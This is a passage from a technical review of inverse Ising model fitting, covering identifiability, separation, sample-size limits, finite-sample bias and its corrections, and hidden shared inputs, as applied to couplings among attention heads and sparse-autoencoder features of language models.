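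Three units that always agree show why the condition is needed. Since $s_3$ determines both $s_1$ and $s_2$, units 1 and 2 are independent given unit 3, and the same holds for the other two pairs. Without the condition, the theorem would therefore give a network with no links for three perfectly correlated units. *Information-theoretic limits of selecting binary graphical models in high dimensions* (Santhanam and Wainwright, 2009) reaches the same case by taking a limit. Three units can form a chain in three ways, depending on which unit is in the middle. As the two couplings go to infinity, all three chains approach the same distribution, with half the probability on all-on and half on all-off, and in that limit no data could distinguish them.

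Large finite couplings are identifiable but hard to estimate precisely. Two units without fields have a correlation of $\tanh J$, which is 0.995 for $J=3$. Overestimating that correlation by 0.001 raises the inferred coupling from 3.00 to 3.11, whereas the same error at $J=0.1$ raises it by only 0.001.

Marinari and Van Kerrebroeck (2009), in *Intrinsic limitations of inverse inference in the pairwise Ising spin glass*, tested how well couplings can be inferred in networks of 10 and 20 units with random couplings. They computed the correlations exactly, by summing over all states, and passed them to an iterative algorithm called susceptibility propagation. The errors became large as the couplings approached the strength at which a very large network would develop many separate clusters of states, and eventually the algorithm stopped converging. Exact correlations determine the couplings uniquely,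 so the algorithm caused this failure, despite the reference to intrinsic limitations in the paper's title. A more general finding was that small random errors added to the correlations produced errors in the couplings that were several orders of magnitude larger, especially when the couplings had little effect and the correlations were small.

### Copies, functions and missing states

Suppose unit 2 is an exact copy of unit 1, and unit 1 has a coupling of 0.8 with unit 3. In a regression that predicts unit 3, only the sum $J_{13}+J_{23}$ matters, so 0.8 and 0 fit as well as 0.4 and 0.4, or 5 and $-4.2$. An L2 penalty selects the even split. An L1 penalty is the same for every split in which neither part is negative, so the reported numbers can depend on where the optimiser started.

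The coupling between the copies has a different problem. Unit 2 predicts unit 1 perfectly, so raising $J_{12}$ always makes the prediction more confident and increases the likelihood. Statisticians call this separation. In general, it occurs when some weighted sum of the other units, plus a constant, is never negative when unit $i$ is on, never positive when it is off, and not always zero. Scaling up the weights and the constant then always improves the fit, so the estimates diverge. This happens even if the sum is zero in some samples, although the prediction is then perfect only in the others.

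The simplest case is a unit that never changes state. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the best field for such a unit is infinite. A unit that is a function of others often causes separation too. If feature 3 is on exactly when features 1 and 2 are both on, then $s_1+s_2-1$ is positive when feature 3 is on and negative otherwise. But if feature 3 is on exactly when features 1 and 2 agree, no weighted sum of the two predicts it. When the four possible states are equally common, the pairwise fit is finite and sets every coupling to zero, even though any two of the units determine the third. The pairwise model cannot represent this dependence because it involves all three units at once.

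The estimates can be finite even though every recording of a large system lacks nearly all possible states. They become infinite when the missing states follow a pattern that fields and couplings can express. For the full likelihood, this happens exactly when some non-constant $E(s)$ of the form above takes its largest possible value at every recorded state. Adding a larger multiple of that $E$ to the exponent then always raises the likelihood.

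Two features that are never on together meet this condition. The likelihood can always be increased by making their joint activation less probable, so the estimated coupling goes to minus infinity. This estimate is correct if the features exclude each other by nature, as detectors for Monday and Tuesday might. But two independent features that are each on in 1% of samples are on together in only one of every 10,000 samples on average, so a recording of 10,000 samples has a 37% chance of never showing them on together. The estimate is then minus infinity even though the true coupling is zero. With 100,000 samples the chance falls to about 0.005%, so more data can remove separation that arises by chance, but not separation between features that exclude each other by nature.

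A penalty makes the estimates finite in both cases, but it also determines their size. For a unit and its exact copy, the L1-penalised coupling is $\tfrac12\ln(2/\lambda-1)$. This is 2.79 at $\lambda=0.0075$, the value Lokhov and colleagues' rule gives for 256 heads and 10,000 samples, and 3.94 when $\lambda$ is ten times smaller. From the data, we can infer only that the coupling is large. Separation also distorts estimates in less extreme recordings, as a form of finite-sample bias.

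### When exactly $k$ features are on

A TopK autoencoder turns on exactly $k$ features for every input, unless some of the $k$ entries it keeps are zero or negative. Bhalla and colleagues tested their Ising method on synthetic data using TopK autoencoders with 512 features and $k$ from 3 to 25. With $k=4$, about 2.8 billion of the about $10^{154}$ states are possible. The appendix that requires every state to have positive probability mentions that TopK fixes the number of active features, but only as a reason to reject Gaussian models.

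The consequences for the couplings follow from the Ising formula in a few lines. What follows is a derivation, not a published finding.

Code the features as $x_i=1$ for on and $x_i=0$ for off, so that $\sum_ix_i=k$ in every sample. Choose any numbers $a_i$, one for each feature, and replace

$$J_{ij}\to J_{ij}+a_i+a_j,\qquad h_i\to h_i-(k-1)a_i.$$

The new couplings add $\sum_{i<j}(a_i+a_j)x_ix_j$ to the exponent. Each feature that is on contributes its $a_i$ once for every other feature that is on. There are always $k-1$ of those, so the sum equals $(k-1)\sum_ia_ix_i$. The new fields subtract this amount, so every allowed state keeps its probability.

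Adding one constant to all the fields changes nothing either, because it adds the same amount to the exponent of every allowed state. There are thus $N+1$ independent ways to change the parameters without changing the distribution. For 512 features that is 513 out of 131,328 parameters. The loss looks small, but it affects every coupling. Setting all the $a_i$ to the same large negative number makes every coupling negative, and a large positive number makes every coupling positive. The sign of a single coupling is therefore not identifiable. (The $\pm1$ coding has the same freedom: adding $b_i+b_j$ to the couplings and subtracting $(2k-N)b_i$ from the fields leaves the distribution unchanged.)

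Certain differences between couplings are still identifiable. For any four features $i$, $j$, $l$ and $m$, the contrast

$$J_{ij}+J_{lm}-J_{im}-J_{lj}$$

does not change, because each of the four $a$'s enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It is also measurable. Fix $k-2$ other features as on, and compare the four states that add the pairs $ij$, $lm$, $im$ and $lj$. The contrast is the logarithm of the product of the first two probabilities divided by the product of the last two. It measures whether features $i$ and $l$ differ in which partner they favour. It does not measure whether either of them attracts a partner.

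In a small example with four features, exactly two are on in each sample. Features 1 and 2 are on together in 30% of samples, features 3 and 4 in another 30%, and each of the four remaining pairs in 10%. All the parameter sets below give exactly these probabilities, with features coded as 0/1 and $Z$ summed over the six allowed states.

| | $J_{12}$ | $J_{34}$ | The other four couplings | $h_1,h_2$ | $h_3,h_4$ |
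|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs attract | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the other pairs interact, and they repel | 0 | 0 | −1.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Only features 1 and 2 interact | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | −0.55 | 0.55 |
| Every pair repels | −0.90 | −0.90 | −2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The contrast $J_{12}+J_{34}-J_{14}-J_{32}$ is 2.20 in every row. The data cannot determine which features are coupled or the signs of the couplings. If only the couplings are penalised, a very small L1 penalty is the same for the first and third rows and larger for the others. A very small L2 penalty selects a solution that is not in the table, with couplings of 0.73 for the two favoured pairs and $-0.37$ for the rest.

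Separation also occurs with pseudolikelihood. Exactly $k$ features are on in every sample, so feature $i$ is on when $k-1$ of the others are on and off when $k$ of them are. The sum $k-\tfrac12-\sum_{j\neq i}x_j$ is therefore $+\tfrac12$ when feature $i$ is on and $-\tfrac12$ when it is off. This means every regression is perfectly separated for any number of samples, and without a penalty all the couplings can diverge to minus infinity together.

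With an L1 penalty, the regressions for the four-feature example give finite couplings. In the $\pm1$ coding, with samples in exactly the proportions above, the couplings are $-1.83$ for the two favoured pairs and $-2.11$ for the other four at $\lambda=0.01$, and $-2.99$ and $-3.27$ at $\lambda=0.001$. Features 1 and 2 are on together three times as often as features 1 and 3, yet their coupling is negative for $\lambda$ below 0.2 and zero above. The contrast, however, is 0.56 at $\lambda=0.01$ and 0.55 at $\lambda=0.001$, and the correct value in this coding is 0.55.

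A dictionary of 512 features would probably behave better. Shifting all the couplings of one feature changes 511 terms in the L1 penalty, which favours solutions in which most couplings are zero. A researcher may well want such solutions, but they depend on an assumption of sparsity that the data can only partly support. A recording can show that most contrasts are near zero, but not that the couplings behind them are zero rather than, say, all $-0.5$. This matters for Bhalla and colleagues because they interpret mostly positive couplings in a group as meaning that its features jointly span a concept, and mostly negative ones as meaning that each feature covers a separate part of it.

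The argument holds only if exactly $k$ features are on in every sample. BatchTopK autoencoders, which Bhalla and colleagues used for their fit to Llama 3.1-8B, keep the largest entries across a batch of inputs, so the number of active features equals $k$ only on average. If $K$ features are on in a sample, the replacement above changes the exponent by $(K-k)\sum_ia_ix_i$, which is generally nonzero when $K \neq k$. The couplings are then identifiable, provided the data have no other gaps, but they are poorly determined if $K$ varies little.

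Fitting only some of the features also loosens the constraint, since the number of features on within the subset varies from sample to sample. The remaining dependence is usually weak. If 4 of 512 features are on at random, any two of them have a correlation of about $-0.002$. But a badly chosen subset can bring the problem back. For example, in a batch of sentences that each name one day of the week, the number of weekday features that are on, out of seven, might be the same in every sentence.

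Attention heads split at their medians avoid the problem. The split fixes each head's average over the recording, but the number of heads that are on can still vary from example to example. Attention weights sum to one within each head, so they impose no constraint across heads.

### How many samples any method needs

Identifiability concerns unlimited data. With a finite recording, a natural goal is to find which couplings are nonzero, and there is a minimum number of samples below which no method can do this reliably. Santhanam and Wainwright derived such limits for Ising models without fields. Let $\alpha$ be the size of the weakest nonzero coupling. If

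$$B\le\frac{\ln N}{2\alpha\tanh\alpha},$$

then for every method there is some network on which it gives the wrong answer at least half the time, even if it knows the strengths of the couplings in advance. For 256 units and $\alpha=0.1$ the limit is 278 samples, and for 30,000 units it is 517. Halving $\alpha$ roughly quadruples both.

The proof shows why $N$ has so little effect on the number of samples needed. It bounds how many samples it takes to tell which of the $N(N-1)/2$ possible networks with a single coupling produced the data. Identifying the network requires information equal to the logarithm of the number of candidates, and each sample supplies at most about $2\alpha\tanh\alpha$, or about $2\alpha^2$ when the coupling is weak.

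The proof for the number of partners uses groups of $q+1$ units, all coupled to one another, and then removes one coupling. The two units that lose their coupling still agree nearly all the time, because both are coupled to the rest of the group. The missing coupling can be detected only from samples in which they disagree, and these become exponentially rarer as the total strength of a unit's couplings grows. The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with that strength.

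In the chain of three units, raising the couplings from 0.8 to 4 reduces the share of samples in which the ends disagree from 28% to about 0.07%. Lokhov and colleagues point out that negative couplings can make a chain much easier to tell from a closed loop. A chain with two strong negative couplings has two most probable states, in which the middle unit differs from both ends, while a closed loop with three such couplings has six. A few samples are therefore enough to tell them apart. In their simulations, grids of positive couplings needed more samples than networks with mixed signs.

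A network with many partners per unit can avoid the exponential growth only if its couplings are weak, at most of order $1/q$. Santhanam and Wainwright prove that even then any method needs at least a constant times $q^2\ln N$ samples. They also show that a search through all candidate networks succeeds with about $q^3\ln N$ samples when the couplings are of order $1/q$ and their strengths are known. The number of samples Barber and Drton require for their information criterion grows in the same way, so under additional assumptions a practical method can come within a factor of about $q$ of the minimum.

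The exact exponents are less settled. The 2009 text has a factor $e^{\omega/4}$, where $\omega$ is the largest total strength of any unit's couplings. Nguyen and colleagues and Vuffray and colleagues quote the same theorem with a factor equivalent to $e^{\omega}$. For the factor $e^{cg}$ from the previous section, Lokhov and colleagues place the best possible $c$ between 1 and 4. They prove that $c = 8$ is enough for pseudolikelihood with a cut-off and $c = 10$ for logRISE, but they measured 5.2 and 3.8, respectively.

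Such guarantees are therefore useful for how the requirement grows and useless for planning a recording. Vuffray and colleagues prove that interaction screening recovers any network without fields once $B$ exceeds

$$\max\!\Big(\frac{q}{16},\frac1{\alpha^2}\Big)\,2^{18}\,q(q+1)^2\,e^{6\beta q}\,\ln\frac{3N^3}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\beta$ is the strongest coupling and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable chance of error. For 25 units with at most four partners each, couplings between 0.4 and 1, and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this comes to about $6\times10^{19}$ samples. Lokhov and colleagues needed 5,000 for a network of similar size and strength.

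The weak dependence on $N$ also requires an L1 penalty. Without one, the required number of samples $B$ grows almost in proportion to $N$ in Lokhov and colleagues' analysis. Abbara and colleagues studied unpenalised pseudolikelihood on very large, sparse networks that look like trees around each unit, with no fields and moderate couplings. They calculated that the method can distinguish present from absent couplings once $B$ exceeds $2N$, which would mean 512 samples for 256 heads and about 65,000 for a dictionary of 32,768 features. Separation offers a partial explanation for the factor of two, because with fewer than about two samples per predictor, some weighted sum of the predictors will usually separate even random outcomes.

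SAE features need many more samples than these figures, because they are off nearly all the time. For two independent units that are each on half the time, the variance of the estimated coupling is about $1/B$. If each is on in 1% of samples, the variance rises to about $640/B$, mainly because both are on in only one sample in 10,000. Estimating their coupling as precisely as 500 samples would for the first pair therefore takes about 320,000 samples. These samples must also be independent, which neighbouring tokens in a document are not.

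## How biased are the estimates when samples are limited?

Estimates from a short recording are biased as well as noisy. Maximum likelihood and pseudolikelihood both tend to overestimate the magnitude of couplings. This finite-sample bias is negligible for two units but grows with the number of units. With a few hundred units, it can change what a researcher concludes about the whole network.

### The bias for two units

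Suppose two units have a coupling $J$ and fields known to be zero. Their correlation is $c=\tanh J$, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the coupling is $\hat J=\operatorname{artanh}\hat c$, where $\hat c$ is the correlation measured in the recording. Although $\hat c$ is unbiased, $\hat J$ is biased away from zero because artanh gets steeper as the correlation gets stronger. Overestimating the correlation's strength therefore changes $\hat J$ more than underestimating it by the same amount.

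For $J=0.8$ the correlation is 0.664, and with 100 samples its typical error is 0.075. If the measured correlation is too high by that amount, the estimated coupling is 0.948. If it is too low by the same amount, the estimate is 0.676. The average of the two is 0.812. Expanding artanh to second order gives the general formula:

$$\langle\hat J\rangle-J\approx\frac12\cdot\frac{2c}{(1-c^2)^2}\cdot\frac{1-c^2}{B}=\frac{c}{(1-c^2)B}.$$

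The first two factors are half the second derivative of artanh, and the third is the variance of $\hat c$. The bias has the same sign as $c$, so it shifts $\hat J$ away from zero. Here it is 0.012, less than a tenth of the random error in $\hat J$, which is 0.134. The bias also shrinks faster as $B$ grows, in proportion to $1/B$ rather than $1/\sqrt B$.

### Why more units make it worse

If the researcher does not know that the fields are zero and estimates them too, the bias exactly doubles, to $2c/((1-c^2)B)$. For a weak coupling, the two biases are close to $J/B$ and $2J/B$, or one $J/B$ for each parameter in the regression that predicts one unit from the other. This pattern continues with $N$ units, where each regression has $N$ parameters and the bias is about $NJ/B$, as long as the couplings are weak and $N$ is much smaller than $B$.

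The regression overestimates the couplings because tanh flattens away from zero. It predicts the average of $s_i$ as $\tanh(h_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}s_j)$. Each estimated parameter has a random error of about $1/\sqrt B$, and the $N$ errors add up to an error inside the tanh with a variance of about $N/B$. This error pulls the average value of the tanh towards zero, so larger couplings are needed to reproduce the averages in the data.

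When $N$ is a sizeable fraction of $B$, this approximation is too optimistic. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, showed that logistic regression can be biased even with five or ten observations per predictor, numbers often assumed to be safe. They analysed the limit where the numbers of predictors and observations grow together in a fixed ratio. In one example, the true log-odds have a variance of 5, so most of the true probabilities lie between 0.01 and 0.99. The estimated coefficients are then on average 1.17 times their true values with ten observations per predictor, and 1.5 times with five. This factor is the same for every coefficient and depends only on the ratio and the overall strength of the signal.

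A common factor would matter little to someone who only wants to know which couplings are largest. Random error is the bigger problem for them, and the textbook formulas understate it. In a simulation with 800 predictors and 4,000 observations, Sur and Candès found that the estimates for predictors with no effect had a standard deviation of 4.75, while the textbook formula gives 2.66. About 11% of these predictors passed a significance test that only 5% should pass. At the stricter 0.01% level, about 14 times as many passed as should have. A fit to 256 units tests tens of thousands of pairs, so it needs strict levels, where the usual tests are most misleading.

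In *Ensemble Inhibition and Excitation in the Human Cortex*, Zanoci, Dehghani and Tegmark (2018) complain that many papers on neurons report no uncertainties for their couplings. They estimated uncertainties for 92 neurons by taking a random walk through parameter values around the best fit and recording how far the parameters moved from it. The average uncertainty of a coupling was 0.004. They had over 2,500 time bins per neuron, so they largely avoided the problems of regressions with many variables relative to the number of samples.

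Sur and Candès assume independent Gaussian predictors, though their formulas also held in a simulation where predictors took the values 0, 1 and 2, each fairly common. The units of an Ising model are correlated, and sparse-autoencoder features are active far less often than any of those values occurred. The factor of 1.5 is therefore only a rough guide to the size of the bias and should not be used to correct the estimates.

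### A benchmark with known couplings

The most direct test for Ising models comes from Kloucek, Machon and colleagues (2023), in *Biases in Inverse Ising Estimates of Near-Critical Behaviour*. They used the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, in which every unit has a random coupling with every other. They summarised the strength of a network by a temperature,

$$T=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt N},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the couplings. Strong couplings mean a low temperature. In a very large network whose couplings average about zero, the behaviour changes at $T=1$. Above it the units fluctuate freely, and below it the network gets stuck in one of many clusters of states. Near the boundary, which physicists call the critical point, correlations are large and the network responds strongly to small changes. Some neuroscientists think that the brain keeps itself close to such a point,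 so the distance from it is a quantity people want to measure.

Kloucek and colleagues simulated networks of 50 to 800 units and refitted them by pseudolikelihood without a penalty. Most of their results are for 200 units, with 21 random networks at each temperature and a sample count $B$ between 1,000 and 50,000. With many samples, the variance of the inferred couplings was linear in $1/B$, and extrapolating to $1/B=0$ gave the true variance. At $B=1{,}000$, however, the inferred temperature was about 0.4 times the true one, even at the temperatures where the method worked best. At lower temperatures, separation occurred and the inferred couplings diverged.

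Kloucek and colleagues attribute the excess spread to the bias of individual couplings away from zero, but random error also widens the distribution. For example, 1,000 samples from 200 units with no couplings, whose true temperature is infinite, would give an inferred temperature of about 2. The theory of Sur and Candès helps to separate the two effects. At a temperature of about 1.2, the benchmark has roughly the same signal strength as their example and the same five samples per unit. Multiplying every coupling by 1.5 would alone lower the inferred temperature to 0.67 of the true value. A rough calculation that adjusts their formulas for the correlations among units gives each coupling a random error of about 0.10, compared with a typical true coupling size of 0.06. Together, the two effects lower the inferred temperature to about 0.45 of the true value, close to what Kloucek and colleagues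 found.

The error also changes how the fitted network behaves. Each fitted model was simulated to measure its total correlation, $C^2=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2$, which rises steeply near the critical point. For networks well above that point, the fitted models had a higher $C^2$ than the true ones. A researcher who fitted such a model to a short recording would therefore conclude that a weakly coupled system was close to critical.

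To estimate how many samples are enough, they fitted the inferred temperature $T^*$ with the curve

$$T^*=\frac{2}{\pi}\,T_\infty\arctan\!\big(B/\tilde B\big),$$

where $T_\infty$ is the value for unlimited data. At $B=\tilde B$ the inferred temperature is half of $T_\infty$, and getting within 10% takes about $6.3\,\tilde B$ samples. For 200 units $\tilde B$ was at least about 1,000, and it varied greatly with the true temperature, which nobody knows in advance. It also grew in proportion to $N$, as one would expect if the trouble comes from having $N$ parameters in each regression. Getting within 10% thus takes at least 6,300 samples for 200 units, and about 8,000 for 256 attention heads if they are as densely coupled as the benchmark. Xu's fit of attention heads used 2,000.

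### Two brain states that turned out to be one

Kloucek and colleagues then analyzed brain scans of one person at rest, taken after meditation on some days and without it on others. The scans recorded 399 brain regions, and a region counted as on when its signal was above its own average. The days with meditation provided 4,248 samples, and the days without provided 9,440. The inferred temperature was 0.98 with meditation and 1.33 without, so meditation appears to move the brain to a more strongly coupled state.

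But the two recordings differ in length. When the researchers cut the longer one down to 4,248 samples, its inferred temperature fell to that of the shorter one, and the difference between the conditions disappeared. Below about 2,000 samples, the fit failed because of separation. Fitting the arctan curve to subsamples of the longer recording gave $T_\infty=1.72$ and $\tilde B=3{,}465$. With these values, the curve gives a temperature of 1.33 at 9,440 samples and 0.97 at 4,248, so one underlying state accounts for both results. The researchers found no evidence that this brain was near a critical point.

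Researchers studying language models are likely to make comparisons of this kind, for instance between two kinds of text or two stages of training. The comparisons are reliable only if both recordings have the same number of samples, and even then the bias could differ if the units are on more often in one recording than in the other.

### Two corrections

Kloucek and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the bias. The first, which the statistician David Firth proposed in 1993, changes the quantity that each regression maximises to

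$$\ln\mathcal L+\tfrac12\ln\det F,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how sharply the data determine the parameters. $F$ is large when the predicted probabilities are near one half and goes to zero as the couplings go to infinity, so the extra term favours moderate couplings. In the example of two units with zero fields, the estimate becomes

$$\tanh\hat J=\hat c\,\frac{B}{B+1}.$$

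The small reduction in $\hat J$ is about $\hat c/((1-\hat c^2)B)$, which is the bias derived above. Firth's method also keeps the estimate finite under separation. If the two units agree in all 100 samples, the ordinary estimate is infinite and Firth's is 2.65. In the benchmark, at $T=0.57$ with 1,000 samples, Firth's method reduced the largest inferred parameters from about 400 to about 4.

The second correction divides all the ordinary estimates by the same number. To find that number, the researchers tried different divisors, each time simulating the rescaled model for as many samples as the recording had, until the simulation's $C^2$ matched that of the data. The correction fails when separation has already made some of the couplings enormous.

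The table gives the errors for one network of 200 units with 10,000 samples, at $T=1.025$.

| Method | Error in temperature | Error in $C^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudolikelihood | −6.9% | +3.4% |
| Pseudolikelihood, rescaled | −6.0% | +0.2% |
| Firth | −4.0% | −7.7% |
| Firth, rescaled | −6.1% | −0.1% |

Firth's method gives the most accurate temperature but the least accurate correlations. Rescaling the estimated couplings corrects the correlations, but removes the advantage in temperature when applied to Firth's estimates. A single rescaling cannot correct both quantities because random error also changes the pattern of the couplings, which multiplying by a common factor cannot fix. All four temperatures are still too low, and Kloucek and colleagues recommend treating them as lower bounds.

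### A fitted model is also too orderly

Researchers often compare models by their entropy, for example to ask how much of a system's structure the couplings explain. This number has a bias of its own, which Macke, Murray and Latham (2013) worked out in *Estimation Bias in Maximum Entropy Models*. The maximum entropy is a concave function of the averages that the model has to match. Random errors in those averages therefore lower it on average, for the same geometric reason that they raise the estimated coupling of two units. If the pairwise model is correct, the entropy of the fitted model is too low by

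$$\frac{m}{2B},\qquad m=\frac{N(N+1)}{2},$$

where $m$ is the number of parameters.

For 256 units and 10,000 samples, the bias is 1.6 nats, the unit of entropy when logarithms are natural. That is about 1% of the 177 nats that 256 independent units would have if each were on half the time. But nearly all of the 1.6 nats would count as structure explained by the couplings, even if the units were independent. The bias grows as $N^2$, while entropy typically grows only in proportion to $N$, so as systems get larger, the result eventually depends more on the amount of data than on the system.

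The bias can be larger when the pairwise formula is wrong. Macke and colleagues tested this on simulated neurons that fire when correlated Gaussian variables cross a threshold, which produces dependencies among three or more neurons. The bias reached about four times $m/(2B)$ and was greatest for large groups with strong correlations and rare firing. They suggest using the factor of four to plan recordings cautiously. Subtracting an estimate of the bias reduced the number of samples needed for ten simulated neurons from about 100 to about 30.

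### Penalties push the other way

Most fits to large systems use a penalty, which biases couplings towards zero. In the two-unit example, an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$ changes the estimate to

$$\hat J=\operatorname{artanh}(\hat c-\lambda)$$

when $\hat c>\lambda$, and to zero when $\hat c$ lies between 0 and $\lambda$. For two units and 100 samples, the rule from Lokhov and colleagues gives $\lambda=0.042$ if the acceptable chance of error is 0.05. The coupling of 0.8 then comes out at about 0.73. The shrinkage is six times the upward bias of 0.012. It also fades more slowly, because $\lambda$ falls as $1/\sqrt B$ and the upward bias as $1/B$. With few units, a penalised coupling is therefore usually too small. With hundreds of units and few samples per unit, the two biases can be of similar size, and there is no simple way to tell which is larger for a given pair.

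Even so, some shrinkage can reduce the error. Bachschmid-Romano and Opper derived the error of a simple estimator for large networks with many weak couplings and split it into the squared bias and a noise term proportional to $1/(B/N-1)$. For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model at $T=1.25$ with five samples per unit, their formula gives a mean squared error of 1.05 times the mean square of the true couplings when the estimator is scaled to be unbiased. This is slightly worse than setting every coupling to zero. Roughly halving the unbiased estimates lowers the ratio to 0.51. With 50 samples per unit, shrinkage reduces the error by at most about 8%.

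Removing bias and making accurate estimates are thus separate aims. Measuring how strongly a network is coupled requires removing the bias, but some shrinkage is worth accepting to get a good estimate of each coupling. Bhalla and colleagues set the strength of their penalty with the extended Bayesian information criterion ($\gamma=0.5$), then grouped features by the sizes of the couplings. Uniform shrinkage would not change those groups much. The larger risk is that the penalty removes real couplings between features with little data.

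### How many samples a text contains

Tokens from one document are not independent, so a million of them provide less information than a million independent samples. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, found that the similarity between a language model's activations at two positions fades with distance, but more slowly in deeper layers. Sparse-autoencoder features also stayed active over longer stretches of text in deeper layers, and removing the most persistent features reduced the similarity. This makes sense if deep features represent things like a topic, which can remain the same for many sentences.

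For two uncoupled units, the effective number of samples for estimating their coupling is

$$B_{\text{eff}}=\frac{B}{1+2\sum_{\tau\ge1}\rho_i(\tau)\rho_j(\tau)},$$

where $\rho_i(\tau)$ is the correlation between the state of unit $i$ at one token and its state $\tau$ tokens later. Suppose that this correlation is $0.9^\tau$ for both units, so that it falls to about a third after ten tokens. The denominator is then 9.5, and a million tokens are worth about 105,000 independent samples. If only one of the units is persistent, nothing is lost, because the sum contains the product of the two correlations.

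The formula assumes that the dependence is the same everywhere in the text. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes a way to check this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B by comparing each token's activation with those from 5 to 20 tokens earlier and looking for changes along the sequence. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with recordings made over time. *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013) estimates the effective number of independent samples in one recording of retinal neurons at about 110,000, or 37% of the total, by comparing the statistical errors in the real data with the errors after shuffling the time bins.

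Overestimating $B$ leads to false couplings as well as overconfidence. In the example above, a chance correlation raises the log-likelihood 9.5 times as much, on average, as it would in a million independent samples. The information criterion does not correct for this, so it accepts partners that it should reject.

### Rarity or mutual exclusion

Sparse features make estimation harder because they are rarely active together. The autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues used for their fit to Llama 3.1-8B has 32,768 features, with an average of 64 active per token. A feature of average frequency is therefore active on one token in 512. Two such features, if independent, are active together on about one token in 262,000, or 3.8 times per million tokens.

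Two independent features of average frequency have a 2.2% chance of never occurring together in a million independent tokens. The dictionary has 537 million pairs, so if all its features were like this, nearly 12 million pairs would never occur together and, without a penalty, would get couplings of minus infinity. If features persist from one token to the next, even more pairs would be missed, because the same number of co-occurrences would be grouped into fewer runs, and a sample would be more likely to contain none of them.

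A penalty prevents the false exclusions, but it also prevents the detection of real ones. In a million tokens, chance predicts 3.8 coincidences between two features of average frequency. If the features truly exclude each other, the absence of those coincidences raises the log-likelihood by only 3.8. With a million tokens, 32,768 features and $\gamma=0.5$, the information criterion requires an increase of 12.1 to accept a new partner. Detecting the exclusion would therefore take about 3.3 million independent tokens. Attraction is much easier to detect, since 17 coincidences in a million tokens are enough.

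The imbalance between positive and negative inferred couplings is therefore unrelated to the language model. Bhalla and colleagues interpret negative couplings as a sign that features divide a concept between them, which is safer when the features are common. If two features are independent and each is on in 1% of tokens, they should coincide about 100 times per million tokens, so never seeing them together in a million tokens would be convincing evidence that they exclude each other. Choosing texts in which the features of interest are common also helps, although the couplings then describe those texts.

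Noise would clearly dominate an unpenalised fit of the full dictionary to a million tokens. With 537 million parameters, the entropy formula gives a bias of $m/(2B) = 268$ nats, while the total entropy of the features would be 463 nats if they were independent and all had average frequency. The formula is accurate only when the bias is small, so the figure of 268 nats should not be taken literally.

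### Checks on a real fit

The simplest check is to refit the model on half of the documents, then on a quarter, with the same settings. Drawing whole documents rather than single tokens preserves the dependence between neighbouring tokens. If the typical size of the couplings keeps rising as the sample shrinks, the estimates from the full recording are probably too large as well.

The $1/B$ law then allows an extrapolation. If an estimate has the form $J+b/B$, the bias at half the samples is twice as large, so

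$$J\approx2\hat J(B)-\hat J(B/2),$$

where $\hat J(B/2)$ is best taken as the average over the two halves. In the two-unit example the expected values are 0.812 and 0.824, and the formula returns 0.800. It requires enough samples for the law to hold, and it fails after separation. It also fails for penalised fits, whose shrinkage follows a different law.

Extrapolating to unlimited data can show that an estimate is biased, but it is less reliable for measuring the size of the bias. For the brain scans without meditation, Kloucek and colleagues fitted an arctan curve that gives a temperature of 1.72 for unlimited data. They also fitted a straight line to the variance of the couplings against $1/B$, and the slope they report implies a temperature of about 2.2. Both values are well above the uncorrected 1.33, but we can't tell from the data which is closer to the true temperature.

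A third check is to simulate data from the fitted model and refit. The fitted couplings are the true couplings for the simulated data, so the researcher can see how the fitting procedure, including its penalty, distorts them. The average difference between the refitted and original couplings estimates the bias, and the scatter of the refitted couplings across repeated simulations estimates the random error. The number of samples in each simulation should match the effective number in the recording, not the token count. Bae and colleagues have published code for simulating Ising models and refitting them by pseudolikelihood.

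It also helps to refit the model after shifting each unit's record by a different number of documents. This preserves how often each unit is on and how long it stays on, but breaks its relation to the other units. Any couplings in the new fit are therefore false, and their sizes show how large a real coupling must be to stand out. Simulating and refitting cannot test whether the pairwise model was right, because the simulated data follow it by construction.

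## What do couplings mean when units share inputs that are not in the model?

When two units respond to something that nobody recorded, an Ising fit gives them a coupling even if neither affects the other. A longer recording only makes the estimate of this coupling more precise. In the chain of three units, for example, leaving out the middle unit produced a coupling of 0.473 between the two ends. The problem affects all the units in a language model, because they all respond to the text, which is not one of the units.

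### Summing out a shared cause

Let $u$ be an unobserved variable that takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, and let it act with weight $w$ on each of two units that have no link to each other. If all fields are zero, the joint distribution is

$$P(s_1,s_2,u)\propto\exp(w\,u\,s_1+w\,u\,s_2).$$

The recording shows only $s_1$ and $s_2$. Their distribution is the sum over the two values of $u$:

$$P(s_1,s_2)\propto e^{w(s_1+s_2)}+e^{-w(s_1+s_2)}=2\cosh\big(w(s_1+s_2)\big).$$

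This is $2\cosh 2w$ when the units agree and 2 when they disagree. In an Ising model of two units, agreement is more probable than disagreement by a factor of $e^{2J}$. Setting $e^{2J}=\cosh 2w$ gives

$$J=\tfrac12\ln\cosh(2w).$$

For $w=1$ the coupling is 0.66 and the correlation is 0.58. If the two weights differ, the coupling is $\tfrac12\ln[\cosh(w_1+w_2)/\cosh(w_1-w_2)]$, which is negative when the weights have opposite signs. A shared input can therefore produce either a positive or a negative coupling between units that do not interact.

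The shared cause and a direct coupling of 0.66 give these two units identical distributions, so no amount of passive observation of the units can show which explanation is right. An experiment that forces unit 1 on can separate the two explanations. If the coupling reflects a direct influence on unit 2, unit 2 is then on with probability 0.79. If it reflects a shared cause, the probability stays at 0.5.

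With more units attached to $u$, the same sum gives $P(s)\propto\cosh(w\sum_i s_i)$, and pairwise terms alone can no longer reproduce it. For four units the exponent also needs a term $K s_1s_2s_3s_4$. Matching it in every state gives

$$J=\tfrac18\ln\cosh4w,\qquad K=\tfrac18\big(\ln\cosh4w-4\ln\cosh2w\big).$$

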